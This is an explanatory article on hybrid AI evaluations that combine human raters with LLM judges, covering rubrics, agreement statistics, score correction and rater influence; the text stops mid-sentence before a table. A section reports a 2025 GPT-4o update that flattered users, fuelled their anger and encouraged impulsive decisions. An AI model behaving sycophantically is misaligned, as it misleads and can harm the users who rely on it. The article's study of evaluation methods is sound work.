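# Making human evaluators' part in hybrid AI evaluations visible and open to inspection

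## Hybrid evaluation and the points where people enter it

People who build, buy or regulate an AI system test it by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Sometimes the scoring takes no judgement, as when checking whether a sum is right or a program runs. But much of what current systems produce is open-ended text, such as advice, summaries and conversation, and scoring it requires deciding how good each answer is. For a long time, either people judged the answers or a crude formula counted the words each answer shared with a reference text. Since about 2023, the use of LLM judges has spread quickly. An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) instructed to score or compare the outputs of AI systems.

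In a hybrid evaluation of an AI system, the result depends on both human judgements and automated scoring. Raters are the people who score, label or compare the system's outputs. Evaluators include the raters and anyone else whose judgement shapes the evaluation, such as those who wrote the scoring criteria, settled the raters' disagreements or analysed the numbers. The published result is usually a single figure, from which readers can seldom tell who the evaluators were, what they decided or how much they affected the result.

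### Why evaluators combine people with LLM judges

Cost is the most obvious reason to combine human evaluators with LLM judges. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes human annotation as informative but too slow and expensive to scale, whereas an LLM judge can score large numbers of outputs cheaply. People can end up labelling only a small share of the outputs. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, ran LLM judges over more than two million records from retail chatbots and had people label 12,980 of them, fewer than one in 150.

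Hybrid evaluations keep people mainly because an LLM judge makes mistakes of its own. Its scores shift with the wording of its instructions, and it can pick up biases from its training text. It can also be inconsistent. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give answer A five points and answer B four, then fail to prefer A when it compares the two directly. How well a judge matches people also depends on the quality being judged. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 70 papers on text generation and found moderately high correlations between judges and people for overall quality, but median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

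Human evaluators don't correct all of these problems. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), crowdworkers flag fewer errors in assertive prose, and both people and LLM judges tend to favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not they are correct.

Hybrid evaluations divide the work between LLM judges and people in different ways. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) sets out a design in which the judge scores everything and people score a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) recommends letting the judge screen out clearly weak models, so that people rate only the rest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues,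 2025) found company teams whose judge attaches a confidence score to each response. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

### How common hybrid evaluation is

Counts of hybrid evaluations vary a lot, mostly because researchers have counted different things. An early count comes from *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a review of work on testing LLM agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as search. Its literature search dates from June 2024. Of 134 academic sources, 118 (88%) relied only on automated scoring of some kind, 4 only on people, and 12 (9%) on both. Of 27 tools and other sources from outside academia, 12 relied on both, a much higher share.

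A newer and larger count by Yang and colleagues covers 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Over the whole period, 433 papers used both, which is 13% of the total (the paper prints 12.3%) but 64% of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge. Only 254 of the 433 compared the judge's scores with people's. The other 179 may have run the two side by side, and such a paper counts as a hybrid evaluation only if its conclusion depends on both.

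The evidence is thinner for systems already in use or in pilot. Of the 31 practitioners who answered Pan and colleagues' question on this in 2025, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 39%, or about a dozen, did both. The respondents probably skew towards the researchers' own networks. In health care, Zhao, Miao and colleagues' *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers 157 studies of systems that look up documents before they answer. Of these studies, 60% used human evaluation and 26% used LLM judges.

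### A health-advice chatbot, from questions to headline

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that answers the public's health questions. To find out how often the answers are good enough, the company collects 1,100 of them. Two nurses and an LLM judge each score the same 100 answers, and the judge alone scores the other 1,000. If each nurse needs five minutes per answer, the 100 answers take about 17 hours of nursing time, and all 1,100 would have taken about 183 hours.

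A real study resembles this invented one. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, compared an LLM judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot for questions about surgery. The chatbot and the judge ran on the same underlying model and could share blind spots, which is a good reason to involve physicians.

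Human judgement enters before scoring begins, when the team picks the questions. Questions from the chatbot's logs might mostly concern colds, sleep and prescriptions, while questions written by doctors will probably include far more about chest pain and drug interactions. The same chatbot can score quite differently on the two sets. Collaco and colleagues used both kinds. Physicians wrote 132 questions, including edge cases, to develop the judge's instructions, and the team then used real patients' questions as the test.

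The team must also pick the 100 answers that the nurses will see. These form the calibration set, the outputs that both people and the LLM judge score so that the team can check or correct the judge. A random draw keeps roughly the usual mix of good and bad answers. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, instead used 225 answers that the judge had marked correct and 225 it had marked incorrect. This gave the human checkers plenty of failures to examine, but such a sample may not reflect the mix in the full set of answers.

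Next comes the rubric, the written criteria for scoring outputs. Someone has to decide what loses marks, such as whether it is a fault to send a person with a mild rash to the emergency department. Collaco and colleagues counted needless emergency referrals as failures, alongside wrong and incomplete answers, but another team could reasonably forgive excess caution.

Human choices also partly determine the scores of the 1,000 answers that no nurse reads, because the team rewrites the rubric as instructions for the judge. In the Mayo Clinic study, the rubric became a decision tree with tie-breaking rules and worked examples, which the researchers revised after reviewing where the judge and the physicians disagreed on the 132 invented questions.

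The nurses then score the 100 answers, each working alone and without seeing the judge's marks. This guards against anchoring, where seeing someone else's mark influences a person's own judgement. Using two nurses doubles the cost, but it shows the team how much a mark depends on who gave it. Kumar M and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how well their four annotators agree, because only one annotator labelled each record.

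Adjudication is the procedure for settling disagreements between the nurses. In the example, a doctor reads the disputed answers and decides. The Mayo Clinic physicians discussed their disagreements and brought in a third colleague when necessary. A team could also fail any answer that either nurse failed, which is about the strictest rule available. Whatever the rule, each answer ends up with one label, and unless the team kept the original marks, nobody can later tell which answers the nurses disagreed on.

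The team has to set a pass mark to turn scores from 1 to 5 into a result. It might pass answers that score 4 or above, but nothing in the answers makes 4 the right cutoff rather than 3. The team must also decide how closely the judge has to match the human labels before anyone relies on it for the other 1,000 answers. Judges and people can differ in strictness even when they use the same rubric. Collaco and colleagues reviewed 50 responses that the physicians had accepted and the judge had failed. The judge had marked down half of them as incomplete or not specific enough.

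Finally, somebody chooses which results to publish. They could report the pass rate on all 1,100 answers, the nurses' rate on their 100, or the share of answers that could have hurt someone. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge matched the physicians on 93% of exchanges, while the physicians counted only 72% of the chatbot's responses as correct. The paper reports both numbers, but the abstract gives only the 93%. That is reasonable for a study about a judge, though a hurried reader could mistake the 93% for the chatbot's score.

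### Agreement beyond chance

Teams often support their labels with a measure of how well the raters agree. The simplest is raw agreement, the percentage of answers to which both raters gave the same label. It can mislead badly when nearly all answers pass. Take 100 answers from a very good chatbot, and two raters who each pass 95 and fail 5:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 90 | 5 |
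| Rater A fails | 5 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 90 answers out of 100, but they never fail the same answer. Two people who each passed 95% of answers at random, without reading them, would be expected to both pass 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Their expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, slightly higher than the real raters' 90%.

An agreement statistic measures how far raters agree beyond chance. The usual choice for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

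kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The raters above get (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. With a much worse chatbot, the raters might both pass 45 answers, both fail 45 and disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing five of those. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, also corrects for chance agreement and can handle more than two raters, missing labels and graded scales.

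Real figures show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. When researchers working with Yang and colleagues checked whether papers had compared their LLM judge with people, pairs of them agreed 75.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.45. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge and the physicians agreed 93.4% of the time on whether a response was correct. Chance would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was 0.84.

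A low kappa may reflect careless rating, but if the sample contains only a handful of failures, it may just mean that there were too few to show whether the raters recognise the same ones. This is a reason to publish the table of counts next to the statistic. A high kappa does not prove that the raters are right, since two raters can share a mistake. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* points out that reliability (whether another rater would give the same score) is much easier to measure than validity (whether the score captures the quality in question).

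### Visible and inspectable

A human contribution is visible when readers know that it exists and where it entered the process. It is inspectable when its record has enough detail for an outsider to check the contribution and test its effect on the result.

Suppose the company publishes its pass rate with the line "scored by an AI judge and validated by experts". This makes the experts barely visible, since readers learn that they checked the judge, but it gives readers nothing to inspect. The line would be true whether two nurses independently scored 100 randomly drawn answers and a doctor settled their disagreements, or one doctor skimmed twenty of the judge's verdicts and objected to none. An outsider cannot tell which of these happened, or work out what the pass rate would have been with different experts. The line also covers only the checking, so the people who chose the questions,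 wrote the rubric and set the pass mark remain invisible.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. The company might post a spreadsheet with the answers, the rubric and each nurse's marks, but never mention nurses in its report. Anyone who found the file could check the labels, but people who read only the report would assume the scoring was fully automated.

Collaco and colleagues come much closer to having both. The text of their paper describes the physicians' part, and the appendix contains the physicians' labels from before adjudication, the cases they disagreed on and the judge's complete instructions. An outsider could apply a stricter adjudication rule to those labels and see how far the chatbot's 72% falls.

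## How much of a score comes from the people

The size of that fall would measure how much the adjudication rule mattered. Likewise, the influence of any human contribution is how much the result would change if somebody removed or replaced that contribution. Measuring this influence requires calculating the alternative result, which nobody published.

How much of a score comes from people depends on how their labels are used, so counting the labels gives a poor idea of it. In the health-advice example, the nurses scored 100 of the 1,100 answers, or 9%. If the company publishes only the judge's pass rate on the other 1,000, the nurses' labels don't affect that number, although the team might have dropped the judge if it had disagreed with the nurses badly enough. If the company instead uses the labels to correct the judge, the same 100 labels can move the result by many points.

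### Correcting the judge with human labels

Suppose the LLM judge passes 800 of the 1,000 answers that no nurse read. It also passes 82 of the 100 calibration answers, but the nurses, after adjudication, pass only 70 of those. By the nurses' standard, the judge was 12 points too generous on the answers they share. If the 100 were a random draw, it was probably about as generous on the rest. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that removes this error:

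corrected score = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the calibration set

If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, this gives 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68, so the company would report 68%.

If a more lenient pair replaced the nurses and passed 78 of the same 100 answers, the corrected score would be 0.80 + (0.78 − 0.82) = 0.76. That is 8 points higher, with the same chatbot and the same judge. A buyer who requires 75% would reject the chatbot based on the first pair's labels but accept it based on the second's.

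Each human label counts for 1/100 of the average it belongs to, and each of the judge's verdicts on an unlabelled answer counts for 1/1,000. If a nurse changes one label from fail to pass, the corrected score rises by one point, as much as if the judge had changed its verdicts on ten unlabelled answers from fail to pass.

The correction works on real data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models and pick the better one. For three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, they kept a random tenth of the votes as a calibration set and used an LLM judge in place of the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits. In some comparisons, the judge's uncorrected 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate missed the rate from the full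 human vote every time. With a tuned version of the correction, the intervals contained that rate about 90% of the time, as they should, but they were 27 to 30 percentage points wide.

The tuned version limits how much a poor judge can add to the noise:

corrected score = human mean on the calibration set + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the calibration set)

The analyst picks λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, which can reduce the noise from the judge. Setting λ to 1 gives back the simpler formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The human mean keeps its full weight whatever λ is, so for any fixed λ, replacing the strict nurses with the lenient ones still moves the result by 8 points.

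### What the standard error leaves out

A careful company would publish its 68% with a standard error, which describes how much the figure would typically vary if the team had drawn different answers. For the simpler formula, Chen and colleagues give the variance as the sum of two parts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the human − judge differences)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of unlabelled answers and m is the size of the calibration set. The first part is 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.00016. The second depends on how often the nurses and the judge disagree. If the nurses failed 15 answers that the judge passed, and passed 3 that it failed, the variance of the differences is 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.1656, and dividing by 100 gives about 0.00166. The total is 0.00182, and its square root gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 60%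 to 76%.

More than nine-tenths of that uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels. If the company had ignored the judge and reported the nurses' own 70%, the standard error would have been 4.6 points, so the judge's thousand extra verdicts added very little precision. Tuning λ to its best value of about 0.59 helps somewhat, giving a score of 69% with a standard error of 3.9 points.

The lenient pair's 76% sits at the top edge of the strict pair's interval, but this doesn't show that the two results differ only by luck, because both pairs labelled the same answers. The judge's terms are identical in the two calculations and cancel out, so the gap depends only on the answers that the two pairs labelled differently. If the lenient nurses passed everything the strict ones passed, plus eight more answers, the gap of 8 points has a standard error of 2.7 and is very unlikely to be chance. If they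 passed 16 answers that the strict pair failed, and failed 8 that the strict pair passed, the gap is still 8 points but its standard error is 4.8, and chance becomes a reasonable explanation. The two headline figures are the same in both cases, so readers can't use them to tell which one occurred.

The standard error next to the 68% therefore leaves out the choice of raters. It is calculated as if the nurses' labels were correct, and it covers only the chance variation in which answers were sampled. A company could publish a correctly calculated interval, and readers still wouldn't know that two other nurses would have moved the whole interval upwards.

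Analysts have some influence of their own, because more than one correction is defensible. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of truly good answers that it passes) and specificity (the share of truly bad ones that it fails):

corrected score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the judge passed 67 of the 70 answers that the nurses passed, and failed 15 of the 30 that they failed. The third formula gives a score of about 66%, while the other two give 68% and 69%. The choice of formula therefore affects the score here, but less than the choice of nurses does. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the third formula has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. A more basic problem, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge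 Evaluations*, is that evaluations typically report the judge's raw score with no interval.

### Rater severity

Swapping panels shows that one is stricter than the other on a particular set of answers. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, turns strictness into a number that belongs to the rater. In its simplest form, for a pass or a fail, it reads:

log-odds of a pass = system quality − item difficulty − rater severity

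The log-odds of an event with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), measured in logits. All three terms use this scale, so the analyst can estimate them together and then ask what would have happened with a different rater.

An answer with a 70% chance of passing under an average rater has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. A rater who is 0.5 logits more severe lowers that to 0.35, or a 59% chance. The same extra severity lowers a 50% chance to 38%, but a 95% chance only to 92%. Severity therefore matters most for middling systems, while a very good chatbot gets nearly the same score from a harsh rater as from a lenient one. On this scale, the two pairs of nurses, at 70% and 78%, are about 0.42 logits apart, under the simplifying assumption that all the answers were equally good.

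Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the model to LLMs, using 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. Graded questions add a term to the formula for the difficulty of moving up each step. The researchers used the human ratings to fix how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, then placed nine LLMs on that human scale. Higher ratings meant more hateful, so a severe rater was one who hesitated to give high ratings. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

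The researchers also reversed the order of the ten questions. This raised severity in the four LLMs where the effect was statistically clear, multiplying the odds against a higher rating by 1.31 to 1.84. On the logit scale that is 0.27 to 0.61, so question order could matter about as much as the harsher rater in the example above. The LLMs rated human-written comments on a touchy subject, and Sachdeva and Boudol did not test the method on LLMs judging other AI systems. The same arithmetic applies there, but the effects may differ in size.

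*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the same family of models to separate the quality of AI outputs from the severity of the people who rated them. Subtracting severity can make scores fairer, but it can also discount a valid concern, because the severe nurse may be the one who noticed the drug interaction. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), the study behind the comment data, calls the same term the rater's "perspective", though it also removed raters whose labels looked poor. The model gives the same estimate under either name. A team that subtracts severity is treating the average rater's standard as the right one, and the data can't show whether it is.

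The best figures here on how much real raters differ come from student essays. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 essays in Portuguese, and 11 of them score another 1,400 in English. On the English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and mildest LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing eleven judges with two people is a bit unfair, since a larger group usually has wider extremes. On a fairer measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as trained raters.

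On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average severity differed by up to 219 points. Their correlations with the human scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, did not reflect this difference, because adding 100 points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could correct.

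A few dozen human scores can set the level of thousands of automated ones, so removing the people would change the results a great deal. Replacing one trained rater with another would change them very little, if trained raters really do differ by only 1%. A gap as large as the 8 points between the nurses is more believable between people who never trained together than between examiners who have practised on the same scoring guide.

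### Deleting the votes that matter most

A deletion test finds the smallest number of human judgements whose removal would overturn a conclusion. In the chatbot example, suppose the conclusion is that the chatbot misses a 70% target. The nurses failed 15 answers that the judge passed. Deleting any three of these from the calibration set of 100 shrinks the average difference between the nurses and the judge from −12 points to −9/97, or −9.3 points, and raises the corrected score to 70.7%, just above the target.

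Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, ran tests of this kind on public leaderboards. These are mostly not hybrid evaluations, since either people or an LLM judge did all the comparing, but the released votes made an exact recalculation possible. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a score and makes its chance of beating another depend on the difference between their scores:

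probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two neighbouring models, deleted the votes that contributed most, and recomputed the whole ranking without them. This recomputation confirmed every change of rank they report, though deleting even fewer votes might sometimes have been enough.

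| Leaderboard | Who compared the answers | Judgements deleted to change first place | Share of all judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two Chatbot Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4. Both votes were losses to much lower-ranked models, one in 43rd place and the other in 45th.

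Huang and colleagues searched for the worst case, and deleting two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The top two models were practically tied, so the two votes could determine which ranked first while barely affecting either model's score. The voters weren't necessarily wrong, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer. In the NBA data, where results don't depend on a rater's taste, deleting 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

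MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions, held up much better. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and questions may be the reason. That is plausible, but they also find that fragility depends on the gap between the models' scores, and MT-bench compares only six models. Neither human nor LLM judges consistently produced more robust rankings.

### The rubric writer

Someone who writes a rubric may never score an answer, so deleting labels won't reveal that person's influence. The obvious test is to keep the answers fixed and change or remove the rubric.

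*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) compares the scores LLMs gave with and without a rubric validated by people. Four LLMs wrote treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, and the same four then scored them all on seven clinical questions. They scored each recommendation once with a rubric specific to the patient, which three senior diabetologists had validated, and once from their own knowledge. Mean scores were lower with the rubric on every question, by 7.69 to 49.64 points out of 100. The largest drop was on cost-effectiveness, where the criteria included Korean insurance rules that an LLM was unlikely to apply unless someone had written them down.

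The rubric also changed the comparisons between systems. Half the recommendations came from LLMs that had reference documents. These scored 10 to 17 points higher than the others without the rubric, and 20 to 72 points higher with it. Recommendations by the model Gemma-4 scored higher than those by Qwen-3.5 without the rubric, but lower on all seven questions with it. By contrast, telling the LLMs to score strictly instead of leniently lowered scores by only about 2 points on average.

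This difference may not all be due to what the diabetologists approved. With the rubric, the LLM gave each element 0, 1 or 2 and a formula added up the marks. Without it, the LLM picked a number from 0 to 100. Marking each element separately might lower scores whatever the elements are, and the study's design can't separate that effect from the effect of the approved content. Baek and colleagues also didn't compare either set of scores with clinicians' own, so they show that the rubric changed the scores a lot, but not that it made them more accurate.

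Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a rubric's text could help predict an LLM judge's verdicts. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to guess whether the judge had passed an answer, showing it the text of the criterion but not the answer. It did better than chance on both HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and a set of research questions.

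Some of this is to be expected. A criterion such as "advises seeing a doctor" is easy to satisfy and "gives the correct starting dose" is hard, so anyone could guess a fair number of verdicts from the criteria alone. To control for this, the researchers ran two counterfactual tests. In the first, they kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

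The wording of the rubric predicts the verdict, yet reversing what the rubric asks for usually leaves the verdict unchanged. The clinicians' actual instructions therefore seem to have influenced this judge less than the classifier's success would suggest. The percentages call for some caution, because some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug fails both a criterion that it recommend the drug and a criterion that it warn against it. The judge was also a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed material. Stronger judges may well follow a rubric better. Bagaria and colleagues claim an association between rubric text and verdicts, not a cause.

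### Influence compared with what?

A sceptic could object that influence isn't a property of the nurses, because it changes with what they are compared to. In the chatbot example, the strict nurses' influence is 12 points compared with the judge's uncorrected 80%, 8 points compared with the lenient pair, and zero compared with another pair who would have given the same labels. A company could therefore make the human part look small through its choice of comparison.

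In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested how much the choice of evaluators affects a ranking by replacing experts' labels with crowdworkers' in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Replacing the labels didn't change the ranking of the six models.

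The same replacement had a sizeable effect on individual verdicts but did not change the ranking, partly by luck. Changing the raters shifted the models' win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and two neighbouring models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places. If the models are evenly spaced and the shifts are independent of one another, Jha puts the chance of at least one change of rank at 28% for six models, 86% for ten and more than 99.9% for twenty. The 9.2% also depends on the choice of denominator, since the same reversals, about 265 of them, make up only 2.5% of all the comparisons in the collection.

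There is no single figure for the influence of a group of raters, because it depends on what replaces their contribution, but that doesn't make the figure arbitrary. The effect of a drug also depends on whether the control group took a placebo or an older drug, so medical researchers state which it was. A report that gives a figure for raters' influence should likewise state which contribution was replaced, what replaced it, and which result changed, so that anyone with the labels can check the figure.

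Some comparisons are also more useful than others. Nurses the company could have hired make a better replacement than imaginary ones who agree with everything, and a reader deciding whether to buy the chatbot cares more about the pass rate than about any single verdict. A team could still cherry-pick the comparison, but it can limit this freedom by committing to one beforehand. Jha wrote down the decision rules before each analysis and reported that the ranking did not change under them.

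In Jha's data, three LLM judges all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company that checked its judge against crowdworkers could therefore advertise a better match with "humans" than one that checked the same judge against experts.

### The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o

Removing a human contribution sometimes changes nothing, even when the people who made it had noticed something important. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

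OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before launch, the update had done well in formal evaluations and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but launched it because the users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

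The launch would have gone ahead without the testers' doubts, so those doubts had no influence on the decision. Human judgement still mattered, because the trial users' preferences counted for a great deal. They outweighed the judgement of the testers, who had more experience of how the model was supposed to behave. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training the update, and it thinks these probably made the sycophancy worse.

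Hindsight probably makes the warning look clearer than it was. The testers hadn't named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their vague unease deserved. The company has since promised to value such checks more, and to block launches on qualitative signals even when the user trials look good. To check whether it does, outsiders would need to see what the testers said before each launch and what the company then decided.

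## What raters are told and what they bring

OpenAI's trial users and its experienced testers formed different opinions of the same GPT-4o update. One likely reason is that the testers knew how the company wanted the model to behave. Such differences fall under evaluator framing, which consists of what evaluators are told about the task and the system, and the background, values and interests they bring.

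### Three parts of evaluator framing

Suppose the company with the health-advice chatbot gives its nurses information about the system by telling them that the answers come from the most capable model on the market. It also gives them instructions and criteria, including a rubric, worked examples and advice such as "if in doubt, fail it". The nurses bring their own backgrounds too. One has spent ten years in an emergency department and is tired of seeing patients with mild rashes there, which may make that nurse harsher on needless referrals than the rubric requires.

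Information about the system, the rating criteria and the nurses' backgrounds deserve separate treatment because the company has different options for each. It can keep information about the system from the nurses, and usually should, because advice about a rash is no better when it comes from a famous model. It has to give the nurses criteria, but it can give them all the same ones and publish them. Since it can't remove a nurse's background, it can only choose whom to hire and tell readers whom it chose.

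The division is harder to apply when a company hires a clinician because of a view the clinician already holds. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored chatbot replies. One of them, Expert C, gave high marks for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A company that agreed could write this rule into its rubric, or it could leave the rubric vague, hire Expert C and get much the same marks. In the second case, it is unclear whether the rule is an instruction or part of the rater's background.

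The answer depends on what the company would have to replace to remove the rule's effect. If the rule is in the rubric, a new clinician will apply it too, so the company would need a new rubric. If the rule is only Expert C's belief, replacing Expert C is enough. The company could check by giving the written rule to clinicians who don't share the view, and the vague rubric to one who does. If it also tells Expert C the reason for the hire, it has added an instruction. Whoever chose Expert C for that reason also counts as an evaluator.

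The same standard can therefore affect the score in more than one way, and an outsider who reads only the rubric will miss a standard that came in through hiring. This doesn't necessarily imply bad intent. Companies hire pharmacists because pharmacists worry about drug interactions, and there is no sharp line between that kind of expertise and an opinion.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

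Jafari and colleagues collected 360 replies from four LLMs to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it. They all had the same instructions and information about the system, so the main source of disagreement is the raters themselves.

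The experts disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Its maximum is 1, and Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was worst on boundaries, where Expert A's average was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. With a pass mark of 3, practically every reply would pass under Expert A and at most 28 under Expert C.

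In interviews afterwards, Expert A said the first question was whether a reply could hurt someone. On boundaries, Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help. Expert C stressed culture and how little information a chatbot has about a user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three applied coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their marks matches none of their judgements.

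The study shows that qualified people can still differ greatly in their ratings despite a shared rubric and a practice session. It is much weaker evidence of how common such differences are, because the researchers picked the three experts for their different specialties and orientations. With only one person per orientation, we can't separate the effect of orientation from that person's general strictness. The paper is also inconsistent about its two harm scales. It defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but the researchers later interpret Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that Expert C saw more harm. Each rater's overall average combines all eight scales, including these two, so the figures for boundaries are safer to rely on.

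### Where background matters less

Other studies have found much smaller effects. Sunkavalli's two trained raters of English essays were almost equally strict, and Jha's ranking didn't change when crowdworkers replaced experts. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested how well a language model could predict individual people's ratings from facts about them. Demographic details generally helped very little, even in combination, except on a set of opinion questions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. On the other four datasets with demographic details, a summary of the person's values, condensed from their other ratings, was more useful than demographics.

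These results are about predicting individual ratings. A trait that barely helps with that can still affect a panel's overall result. Suppose female nurses fail 34% of the chatbot's answers and male nurses fail 28%. Knowing a nurse's sex would hardly help predict a particular verdict, but replacing an all-male panel with an all-female one would lower the pass rate by 6 percentage points.

Research on labelling has found differences between groups of annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers, mainly about labels for training AI rather than evaluating it. It cites findings that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men rating how safe a street looks miss risks that women perceive.

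Raters' backgrounds seem to matter even where the rubric leaves no question of values open. The rubric did leave one open for boundaries, and the psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI ought to disclose. But they disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about replies on ADHD, even though the researchers say the safety constraints are clearer for suicide. Perhaps high stakes bring out differences in how much risk a clinician will tolerate, however firm the guidance is.

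### When the description doesn't match the model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied only what raters were told about the system. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave each person one of six models. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

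A web page introduced the model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they would really use. It described a stronger model to another third (the oversold group) and a weaker one to the rest (the undersold group), so a person using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing to a prospective employer, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks. The ratings before use were:

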